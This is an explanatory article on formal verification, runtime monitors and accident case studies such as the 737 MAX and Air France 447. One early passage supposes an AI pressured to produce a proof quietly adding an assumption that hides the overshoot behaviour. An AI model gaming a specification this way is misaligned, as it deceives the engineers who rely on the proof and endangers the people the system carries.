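*The aircraft is at or below its target, and if it is at its target, the autopilot is in capture or hold mode.*

The statement is true at the start, because a run that begins at the target begins in hold mode. An aircraft below its target rises by at most one step at a time, so it can't pass the target in a single step. It can reach the target only from one step below, where the rules require capture mode, and from there the autopilot levels off. The statement therefore remains true after every step. This argument replaces a search of 6.3 billion states, and it also works with two pilots or with altitudes in steps of one foot. It depends on finding the right statement, and AI can now do much of that work.

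AI also writes verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors. The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. But in 1,947 of the solved problems Vibecheck reported that no violation exists, and the competition doesn't yet require a proof of this. The organisers would discover an error in these results only if another tool found a counterexample or they already knew the answer, so they include some problems with known answers. The air-taxi team likewise included properties it knew to be false, and engineers could take the same precaution with models written by AI.

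AI doesn't change the worst case, because an AI is an algorithm and the theorems about undecidable and PSPACE-complete problems apply to it too. Some true safety properties of compact models may have no short proof that a computer could check quickly. If they all had one, NP would equal PSPACE, which most theorists doubt. AI helps most with designs whose safety has a simple explanation, and an engineer can often choose such a design.

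A kernel also can't check whether the theorem is the right one. In the version of the autopilot that lets the pilot cancel capture, the statement above is no longer always true, because the aircraft can reach its target in plain climb, so the kernel would reject the proof. An AI under pressure to produce a proof could add the assumption that pilots never turn the wheel during capture. The new proof would be valid but would leave out the behaviour that causes the overshoot. Ammann's thesis therefore predicts that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds tools to help people inspect them. AI can also help by searching for surprising consequences of a specification.

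Automatic translation from English has the same weakness. AgentVerify includes a program that uses keywords and templates to turn written requirements into formulas. All of its formulas were syntactically valid, but for 3 of 23 requirements it chose the wrong type of property or the wrong subject. A modern language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but checking that a formula is well formed would still not catch them, so someone has to compare each formula with the requirement's intended meaning.

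AI could draft a model of an operator from a manual in minutes, but engineers still have to observe real people to learn how often nurses skip a step or how pilots behave after a year with a new autopilot. AI does make it easier to try out different assumptions. An engineer could have it write hundreds of versions of the operator model, each with a different delay or mistake, and check them all. The versions that break the safety property would show which behaviours to measure first.

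## Detecting that a system has left the conditions under which it was verified

Once a system is in use, pilots change their habits, sensors wear out, and crews fly through weather that the model left out. A runtime monitor can detect some of these changes. It checks only the current run, so state explosion doesn't affect it. The harder problems are choosing what to monitor and reacting in time.

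### Safe states and valid assumptions

A system's safe envelope is the set of states and operating conditions for which its safety argument holds. A system can leave this envelope by entering an unsafe state, as the altitude autopilot does when the aircraft climbs past its target altitude. It can also leave when something happens that the model doesn't allow, because the assumptions behind the proof then no longer hold, even if nobody is in danger.

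Suppose the target is 5,000 feet and the model allows a climb of only 100 feet per step, but an updraught lifts the aircraft from 4,600 to 4,800 feet in one step. If the air then becomes calm, the proof covers the rest of the climb, because the model includes an aircraft at 4,800 feet. If the updraught continues, the proof no longer gives any reason to expect that the aircraft will stop climbing in time.

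If the proof is correct, the system can leave the safe states only when an assumption has failed. A monitor that checks the assumptions can therefore sometimes give a warning before the system leaves those states, although many of its warnings will come during runs that would have ended safely.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that monitoring the safety property itself instead would be too late, because an alarm would sound only once the system was already unsafe. An ordinary program can often stop and report an error when it finds a bad value, but an aircraft found at 5,100 feet has already overshot its target altitude.

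### Turning assumptions into checks

Most of the assumptions in a proof about the autopilot have a corresponding check:

| Assumption | Check during the flight | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot responds to an alarm within ten seconds | Start a timer at each alarm | A response from a pilot who has misunderstood the alarm |
| The pilot never turns the wheel during capture | Compare each recorded action with the permitted ones | Actions that no sensor records |
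| Each altimeter is within 50 feet of the true altitude | Compare two altimeters, which should differ by at most 100 feet | Two altimeters with the same error |
| The aircraft rises at most 100 feet per step | Subtract successive altitudes | Movement between readings |
| The pilot knows whether capture is armed | None | The pilot's belief |

The last assumption concerns a hidden mental state, so a monitor can only use indirect signs of it. The review article *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes cars that track the driver's gaze and suggest a break if the eyes stop moving. This may detect sleepiness, but a pilot can look at a panel without noticing that one of its windows has gone blank. Actions can be just as ambiguous. The MD-88 captain turned the vertical speed wheel while believing that capture was armed, and a pilot who wanted to cancel capture might have done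 the same.

Sometimes an engineer can rewrite the proof so that it depends on the pilot's action instead of the pilot's belief. For example, the autopilot could ignore the wheel during capture until the pilot confirms that capture should end. A monitor can check for the confirmation, although a pilot who confirms out of habit may still have the wrong belief.

Some properties can't be refuted by any finite observation. For example, "the pilot eventually responds" can't be refuted by an hour of silence, because a response could still come. Adding a ten-second deadline makes the property checkable, but a violation can be detected only after the ten seconds have passed. Finite observation also can't refute a claim about probability with certainty. If a pilot misses at most 5% of alarms, independently each time, the probability of three misses in a row is at most 1 in 8,000, so three misses would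 be strong evidence against the claim but could still happen by chance.

### Monitors derived from a proof

An engineer who writes the checks by hand may forget an assumption. ModelPlex, the method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a theorem prover to derive these checks from the verified model.

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The level x has to stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller runs at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow f between −1 (draining) and 1. The proof requires

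f ≤ (m − x) / ε

because a larger flow could fill the tank before the controller runs again. With a maximum of 1, a level of 0.6 and ε = 2 seconds, the flow may be at most 0.2.

The theorem prover then works out which pairs of consecutive readings the model can explain, and reduces the answer to arithmetic:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_old) / ε

x_new = x_old + f × t

x_old ≥ 0, x_new ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Here t is the time since the controller last ran. If the readings satisfy all of these conditions, the proof applies to that step of the real tank. Mitsch and Platzer divide the work among three monitors:

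- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces a forbidden one with a command that the proof covers.
- The model monitor compares each new water level with the one the model predicts.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the real flow differed from the model by up to a stated amount. If up to 0.05 of extra water per second could enter the tank, the largest safe flow in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

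A simulation tested the controller monitor and the model monitor with a controller that ran every two seconds. After four seconds the controller commanded too much inflow, and the controller monitor triggered a command that drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an extra 0.05 per second flowed in. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was permitted. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the level was still low enough for draining to prevent an overflow.

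That last success depended on the leak being small. If a burst pipe could fill the tank between two readings, no monitor could guarantee safety, so the prediction monitor needs a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. This limit is also an assumption that the engineer has to justify.

Sensor error also makes the equation for x_new too strict. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method so that a monitor accepts readings if some true values within the sensors' error could explain them. If each level reading may be off by up to 0.02 and the model predicts a rise of 0.2, the monitor accepts any measured rise from 0.16 to 0.24. A leak that adds 0.02 in each cycle could pass this check every time, so the controller needs a safety margin large enough to cover it.

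The checks require little computation. For the water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed limiter, the controller monitors contained between 12 and 163 arithmetic and logical operations, and the faster of two automatic methods derived each in less than 25 seconds. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) later turned such monitors into executable programs with a proof of correctness and ran them on commercially available robot hardware.

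If the model lists what an operator may do at each point, the monitor can use the same approach to check whether each recorded action is on the list. A proof that holds whatever the operator does needs no such check, which is another advantage of leaving the operator unrestricted in the model. In either case, the monitor cannot observe what the operator believes.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

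A monitor is useful only if something can act on its alarm. In the Simplex architecture, described by Seto and colleagues in 1998, the alarm switches control from an advanced controller to a simple, verified one. The debate about guaranteed safe AI involves a similar pair of controllers. The advanced controller can be a neural network or any other program too complex to verify, but the switch must happen while the simple controller can still recover. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), engineers use ModelPlex monitors in the same way, but these monitors come with a proof of correctness and also check the physical part of the model.

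A monitor must act early enough to leave the physical system time and space to recover. Suppose an aircraft climbs at 50 feet per second, and the simple controller can reduce this rate by 10 feet per second every second. The aircraft then takes five seconds to level off and gains 125 feet as it does so. If the monitor runs once a second and switching takes another second, the aircraft may climb 100 feet before the simple controller takes effect. The monitor must therefore trigger the switch when the aircraft is at least 225 feet below its target altitude. If the threshold were 200 feet, the aircraft could overshoot even if the monitor and the controller both worked as designed.

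A faulty command is the easiest problem to recover from, because the monitor can discard it before it has any effect. Mitsch and Platzer proved that replacing it with a permitted command restores the guarantee. They also proved that a fallback can recover from a physical deviation if it acts as soon as the deviation starts. But sensors detect a gust only after it has moved the aircraft, so the system needs a margin for the movement that occurs before the fallback acts.

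The simple controller also relies on assumptions. If both controllers read the same faulty altimeter, switching between them doesn't help. A system may also have no action that is always safe. An aircraft has to keep flying, whereas a water tank can drain and a slow robot can usually stop.

Many systems hand control to a person as the fallback. A model should treat this handover as an action that takes time and can fail, because the person has to notice the request, understand the situation and respond correctly. Suppose the autopilot gives the pilot ten seconds to take over, and switches to the simple controller if there is no response. The aircraft climbs another 500 feet during the wait, so the request must come at least 725 feet below the target. If pilots take over in time in 95% of cases, one handover in 20 would leave nobody in control without the simple controller.

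Even if the pilot responds, taking over in the tenth second leaves little time to work out what is happening. A proof in which any touch of the controls counts as a successful handover would not reveal this problem.

### Recalculating risk while a robot dresses someone

A monitor can also recalculate how likely a task is to fail. Running a model checker each time would be slow, but PRISM and similar tools can leave some probabilities as symbols and produce a formula. The monitor then only has to insert the latest estimates.

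*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for a robot that helps people put on clothes such as a jacket. If the garment snags, the robot can ask the person for help through a chatbot, try to free the garment by changing its movement, or abort. The model has ten stages, including one for a snag that gets worse without the robot detecting it. The formula for the chance of clearing a snag has more than forty terms, but a computer can evaluate it almost instantly.

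A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. When the garment snags, the robot asks the person for help with probability 0.6, tries to free it alone with probability 0.35, and aborts with probability 0.05. Its own attempts fail 10% of the time and lead to an abort. If the person's attempt fails, which has probability h, the robot chooses again. The chance that a snag ends in an abort is

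(0.05 + 0.35 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.6h) = 0.085 / (1 − 0.6h)

This is 9% when h = 0.1 and reaches 10% when h = 0.25. The researchers used 10% as the limit for aborted tasks, so we assume the same limit for each snag here.

The system estimates h by combining an initial value with what it has observed in k attempts:

new estimate = (c × initial value + k × observed failure rate) / (c + k)

The constant c determines how much the initial value counts, and recent observations count more than older ones. If the initial value is 0.1 and c is 10, two failures in a row raise the estimate to 0.25, and the monitor reacts. If c is 100, reaching 0.25 takes 20 failures in a row, even if older observations keep their full weight. A small c makes the monitor react to chance failures, while a large c makes it slow to detect that a person has become tired or is in pain.

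In the full design, the robot moves more gently or stops when the estimated risk of an escalating snag exceeds 0.5. Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the formulas over ranges of values and found that a reliable person can make up for a robot that is bad at freeing garments, and the other way round. They tested the robot's immediate reactions to snags and complaints of discomfort in physical trials, but they did not report live trials of the layer that recalculates risk, so they have not shown that its estimates keep up with real people.

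Better estimates also can't correct a mistake in the model. The study requires at least 90% of dressings to succeed, and expresses this as a probability of at least 0.9 of eventually reaching the "complete" stage. But in the published code, the robot returns home after an abort and later starts again, so the probability of eventually finishing is 1, no matter how many attempts it aborts.

### Forecasts that widen when a person does something unexpected

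A robot that moves among people needs to predict where they will go. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the robot judge its own predictions as it moves. Their model assumes that a person is walking to a known goal and usually takes a short route. The probability of each possible step is proportional to

e^(−β × extra distance)

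where the extra distance is how much longer the step makes the route. The number β expresses how confident the robot is in this model. With a high β, the robot expects the person to walk almost straight to the goal, and with β near zero it considers every direction about equally likely.

If a person far from the goal can step one metre ahead, left, right or back, stepping ahead adds nothing to the route, stepping sideways adds about one metre, and stepping back adds two.

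| Step | Probability, β = 10 | Probability, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.9999 | 0.26 |
| Left | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| Back | 0.000000002 | 0.24 |

Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in the two values of β. After each step the person takes, it multiplies its belief in each value by the probability that value assigned to that step, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After the person takes five steps straight ahead, the robot's belief in β = 10 is 99.9%. A single step to the left then lowers it to 13%. The forecast probability that the next step goes left rises from about 0.04% to 22%, so the robot plans a wider detour. The actual system used about ten values of β and gave older evidence less weight.

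To test it, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a small quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with one that always used β = 10 and one that always used β = 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal that was in the robots' model, all three performed similarly. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robots' map, the adaptive robot generally stayed farther from them and reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to a goal that was missing from the model, it kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster.

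The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated quadcopter, so the tests don't show how people and robot would affect each other. The method also underestimates some risks because it takes the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole flight. If five moments each carry a risk of 0.9%, the total could be as high as 4.5%, but the robot would use 0.9% and treat the flight as within the study's 1% limit. The researchers acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on the robot to replan as the danger gets closer.

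A low β can also mislead, because it describes someone who wanders at random. In the example, six consecutive steps to the left then have a probability of only about 1 in 4,000, although a person with an unknown goal on the left would walk that way. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a more cautious approach. When confidence falls, the robot allows for a wider range of movements and avoids every position the person could reach with them. This accounts for someone who keeps walking left but leaves the robot less room to move.

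Faster computers have made such forecasts practical for small groups. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) replaced the full calculation with 8,192 random samples on a graphics processor. This produced about 125 forecasts per second for one person in a timing test, and 11 per second for five people in a room with a real robot. With several people present, the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The researchers therefore added another assumption, that a person standing still will not suddenly move fast. This helped the robot get around, but the assumption can fail. The trials included near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and differences between the model and real behaviour. They also saw people change their path in response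 to the robot, which the model does not account for.

A limit of 1% may be acceptable for a small drone but is far too high for a car. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) calculate that a risk of even 0.1% in every ten seconds would mean a safety violation about every three hours. They argue for limits of 1 in 100 million and tested common prediction models on recordings of German motorway traffic. To test the models under the most favourable conditions, they supplied the lane each driver was heading for. A bell curve, to which Fisac's kind of model reduces in this setting, was reasonably accurate for events with a probability of at least 1%, but for rarer events it was often wrong by several orders of magnitude. They did not test models that update their confidence, but such models react only after a driver has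 done something unexpected, which may be too late if the driver swerves suddenly.

### Unfamiliar sensor readings

A prediction may also be unreliable because the input is unlike anything in the data used to build the model. In *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues address this problem for a wing that can stall, or lose lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. They used data from a wing with vibration sensors in a wind tunnel, at 266 combinations of angle and airspeed. For each combination, they described the vibration energy with a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

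Their monitor applies two tests to a new reading x. It first checks whether any known flight state could plausibly have produced the reading:

μ − zσ < x < μ + zσ for at least one state

It then calculates the probability of a stall given x, treating all the flight states as equally likely. If this probability is at least τ, the answer is "stall". If it is at most 1 − τ, the answer is "no stall", and anything in between is "uncertain". With τ = 0.99, a reading that gives a 90% chance of a stall gets the answer "uncertain".

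A reading can pass either test and fail the other. A broken sensor might report an energy far above anything measured in the wind tunnel. The first test rejects this reading, but the second alone could confidently classify it as a stall because stalled states come closest to it. A familiar reading passes the first test but may fail the second because it is common both just before and just after a stall begins.

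A larger z rejects fewer normal readings but accepts more unusual ones. With z = 2, about 5% of normal readings from a single flight state fall outside that state's range, although some of them fall within the range of a neighbouring state. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues used a proof assistant to check the theorems and generate the monitor, but the guarantees depend on the bell curves being accurate. Ice on the wing could change the vibrations so that an iced wing about to stall produces the same readings as a clean wing in normal flight, and the monitor would then report "no stall".

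Conformal methods do without the bell curve. An engineer collects n readings from normal operation and gives each a score for how strange it is, for example its distance from the nearest reading in the training data. A new reading gets a score in the same way, and then

p = (1 + number of old scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 old readings and the monitor raises an alarm when p is at most 0.01. It does so only if the new reading's score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. If nothing has changed, the new reading is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

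This guarantee requires the readings to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 readings is equally probable. Successive readings from a flight usually are not exchangeable, because a gust affects many of them in a row. Operators' response times stop being exchangeable when the operators learn, get tired or begin to trust the machine. The monitor may be meant to detect such a change, in which case it doesn't matter that the guarantee fails at that point. But if the calibration data come from morning shifts and the monitor also runs at night, it may raise many more false alarms than the guarantee allows.

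The guarantee also doesn't include a detection rate. The monitor will miss a dangerous situation that has an ordinary score, and it may raise an alarm over a harmless new paint colour. Very low false alarm rates need a lot of data, because the smallest possible p with n normal readings is 1/(n + 1). A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 million, the level Cheng and colleagues recommend for predictions, would need about 100 million normal readings before it could raise any alarm.

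### False alarms and late alarms

Even an accurate monitor is usually wrong when it raises an alarm about something rare. Suppose a system is outside its safe envelope in 1 of every 10,000 intervals. A monitor detects 99% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million intervals, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 99 | 1 | 100 |
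| Inside the envelope | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since only one of the nearly 990,000 intervals without an alarm is outside the envelope. If each interval lasts one second, there are about 36 false alarms per hour.

An operator who has dealt with a hundred false alarms for every real one has good reason to ignore the next. This alarm fatigue can undo the benefit of a sensitive monitor. If the monitor detects nearly every departure but the operator acts on only half of its alarms, the two together catch about 50% of departures. A less sensitive monitor might detect 90% of departures but raise a false alarm in only 1 of 100,000 intervals. Nine out of ten of its alarms would then be correct. If the operator acts on 95% of them, the two together catch about 86% of departures. Too many false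 alarms can therefore undermine a proof that assumes the operator responds to each alarm.

Requiring two alarms in a row is a common way to reduce false alarms. If false alarms are independent and departures last long enough, about half of the double alarms in the example are correct, compared with 1% of single alarms. But mist on a camera can cause repeated false alarms for minutes. Waiting for the second alarm also takes time, and at 50 feet per second, each extra second uses up another 50 feet of the autopilot's margin.

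Automatic responses avoid alarm fatigue, but false alarms still disrupt operation. A monitor that levelled the aircraft off 36 times an hour would make the autopilot useless. Engineers can match the response to the strength of the evidence, as in the designs where a robot first leaves more room or moves more gently and stops only if the risk remains high.

Gradual changes in operators' behaviour are especially hard to detect in time. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* notes that operators become less cautious as a machine becomes familiar. A monitor that compares this week with last week may never detect a decline that takes a year, because its baseline declines too. Comparing operators' behaviour with the original measurements avoids this problem, but real faults are usually too rare to provide enough observations quickly.

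## What accidents and deployed systems show about verified assumptions

Accident reports describe people in real emergencies, which volunteers in experiments rarely face, using systems whose designers had counted on a particular response. The cases below test the assumptions that a model of the same system would have needed. They reveal little about how well model checking works, because engineers had justified most of these systems by tests, simulation and judgement.

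### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tend to push the nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. False readings activated it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

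In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, lists four assumptions Boeing made about pilots. Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls. They would need no exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately trim (readjust the stabilizer) to remove the extra force on the control column. They would follow memorised procedures if necessary. Federal guidance allowed four seconds for a response, one to recognise the problem and three to react.

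Boeing therefore rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. The assumption about people behind this rating helped to justify using only one sensor. The next level, "hazardous", would have required a chance of failure below one in 10 million, which generally takes two sensors.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*.

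In flight, the pilots' first reactions were fast. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds. Pulling the column raises the nose but leaves the stabilizer where MCAS has put it, and MCAS went on moving the stabilizer for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. That captain reacted within three seconds, but the crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to work out that they should cut the power to the stabilizer. Measuring only the time to the pilot's first action would have made the response on both flights appear prompt.

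The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabilizer without simulating the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of these effects at once.

A small model could have contained the failure. MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time, out of a possible 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. After the pilots trimmed, it waited five seconds and moved the stabilizer again if the reading was still high. Suppose a pilot undoes only 2 degrees of each movement:

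| Activation | Nose-down movement after MCAS acts | After the pilot trims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5° | 0.5° |
| 2 | 3.0° | 1.0° |
| 3 | 3.5° | 1.5° |
| 4 | 4.0° | 2.0° |
| 5 | 4.2° (the limit) | – |

A model of this needs the stabilizer's position in tenths of a degree, a sensor that can fail, three conditions for MCAS (moving, waiting and off) and two pilot actions. That gives 516 states. If the modelled pilot always undoes the whole movement, as Boeing assumed, the stabilizer never goes past 2.5 degrees. If the pilot may undo less, the search finds the sequence in the table. Allowing every possible pilot action would be less useful, because some of those actions would crash any aircraft.

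The Ethiopian crew cut power to the electric trim, as the procedure required, while the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down. They then had to keep pulling on the column and could no longer trim electrically. They appear from the flight data to have restored the power about half a minute before impact, after which MCAS activated again. To include this failure, the model would also have to represent the order in which pilots trim and cut the power.

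A monitor could have detected the fault in time by comparing each aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. They differed by about 20 degrees throughout the Lion Air flight, and by 59 degrees soon after the Ethiopian aircraft took off. MCAS could activate only with the flaps retracted, so on both flights the disagreement appeared before MCAS first activated. Boeing's revised software compares the sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

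The original design included an alert for such a disagreement, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that it did not work on most of the fleet. Even a working alert would have given the crew another warning to interpret, whereas blocking MCAS requires nothing from them.

*Software is infrastructure* (2025) argues that formal methods could have helped Boeing specify and verify the backup sensors, failure modes and pilot interface if its safety culture had been stronger. That condition matters because the single-sensor design would have passed model checking if Boeing had put its own assumption about pilots into the model.

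### What the pilots of Air France 447 believed

On 1 June 2009, ice probably blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

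In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigator, the BEA, wrote that designers assume a crew faced with a failure will first keep control of the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the problem, so that they can find the right procedure. This crew did neither. The BEA found that the series of failure messages on the display did not help them connect the problem with the procedure.

Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, tried to infer what the pilot believed from what he did. The argument has three steps:

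1. A pilot takes an action only if he believes that it is safe.
2. Someone who believes something also believes that he knows it.
3. A pilot who believes that he knows the conditions are safe cannot also know that he doesn't know this.

With K for "knows", as in the earlier formula about capture, the result is

unsafe action taken ⇒ ¬K_pilot ¬K_pilot (conditions are safe)

The pilot was unaware of a gap in his knowledge. Ahrenbach checked the proof in Coq, a proof assistant, and derived the same conclusion for two other accidents.

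The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is doubtful for a startled pilot, who may act before forming any belief about safety. Ahrenbach also maintains that the pilot can only have pulled up because he thought stall protection was still on. The BEA considered other explanations, including surprise and a fear of flying too fast. Each explanation is compatible with the same movement of the controls, so the logic can't be used to choose between them. Ahrenbach calls the case study overly simplified.

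*Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents* (Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta, 2014) extended the logic CTLK so that an agent can hold beliefs to different degrees. It appears to be the model-checking study of Flight 447 that Wang and Pinto describe. Ahrenbach's study, like that one, used the findings of the official investigation, so it is not evidence that the method would have predicted the accident.

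A model could have represented the pilot's mistaken belief about the controls with three variables: the control mode, the mode the pilot believes is active, and whether the airspeed readings agree. With three possible modes, the model has 18 states. The pilot should never wrongly believe that stall protection is on, but this property fails as soon as the readings disagree and the mode changes by itself. Rushby found the same kind of mode confusion in the MD-88. However, nothing in the model would lead an analyst to expect a pilot to keep pulling up for minutes during a stall.

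The aircraft's computers detected the disagreement between the airspeeds at once and handed control to the crew, but this fallback failed. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but it later stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers treated the angle readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning came back. The monitor had been operating outside the range in which it was reliable, and the crew had no indication that the absence of a warning no longer meant the aircraft was safe.

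Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that dims less important displays after an unsafe input until the pilot corrects it. The computers tracked which mode the controls were in, so such a monitor could have reacted to the first pull on the stick. Ahrenbach was building a prototype but had no results from pilots.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The NTSB found that the cable of its GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes later. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect this change, so it kept steering by the estimate. More than 33 hours after the failure, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody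 was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

The officers assumed that the GPS position was correct and that they would notice if the GPS failed. The receiver displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no valid satellite position. The ship also had Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, but the officers used only GPS to plot their hourly positions.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how the officers explained away other evidence. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected a buoy, assumed it was that buoy without seeing it by eye, and told the captain that the ship had passed it. Later, lookouts reported a yellow light and several high red lights that did not fit the supposed position, but the second officer did nothing. Each officer who accepted the position gave the captain more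 reason to trust it.

A model of this failure needs little more than the receiver's actual mode, the mode the officers believe it is in, and a transition that lets the receiver change mode by itself. A search would then find the mismatch in one step, even if nobody had thought of a loose cable. Predicting that the officers would stay mistaken for more than a day is much harder.

The simplest monitor would have read the receiver's own status signal and sounded an alarm immediately. A monitor that compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm at a difference of two miles would have done so after roughly four hours, since a drift of 17 miles in 33.5 hours averages about half a mile per hour. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice on the last afternoon and found them only about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the final error, so the Loran-C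 readings or his memory of them may have been wrong.

The autopilot had an off-track alarm, which the NTSB says was set at 200 metres. But the alarm relied on the same estimated position as the officers, and by that estimate the ship was on course.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, entered service on American F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. This takeover resembles the switch from an advanced controller to a simple one in the Simplex architecture, with the pilot as the advanced controller.

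The system needs no assumption about the pilot's reaction time, so it can act very late. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second needs roughly 210 metres of height to pull up once its wings are level. A warning that gave the pilot four seconds to respond would have to sound 500 metres higher, at about 710 metres. Fighter pilots often fly and dive below that height on purpose, so they would hear many unnecessary warnings.

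Auto GCAS's designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the ground third. This order makes sense if pilots switch off a system that interrupts them. To avoid nuisance activations, Auto GCAS does not intervene in some situations where an earlier pull-up would have helped. Pilots can also override it.

By the early 2020s, Auto GCAS had been credited with saving at least ten pilots. In one 2016 case, a student blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona and the aircraft fell into a steep dive. Auto GCAS began to pull up before the student regained consciousness. A warning could not have helped in time because the student was unable to respond to it.

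The system's own assumptions are that the terrain map is correct, that the aircraft's measured position is accurate and that the aircraft can complete the manoeuvre. A model could include cases where each assumption is false, and a monitor could check the position against a second source. Neither would help if the map lacked a recently built tower.

### Driver assistance outside its intended conditions

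Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise and take over when necessary. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot in Florida hit a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the driver of the Tesla died. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, during which the car detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. Tesla had designed the system for roads without cross traffic, but drivers could also use it on this one. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

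The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator for car safety, closed a larger investigation in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 that were relevant:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| Left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
| Left the road after the driver switched off the steering function by accident | 111 |

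Misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen these checks. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had done enough.

A model with only the type of road, the grip, the driver's attention and the steering mode could represent all three types of crash. The last type may involve mode confusion, if the driver thinks the car is still steering. The type of road would be easy to monitor, because a car with satellite navigation can look it up before allowing the system to start. Attention is harder to monitor, because sensors in the steering wheel detect force from the driver's hands, and a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone.

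### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

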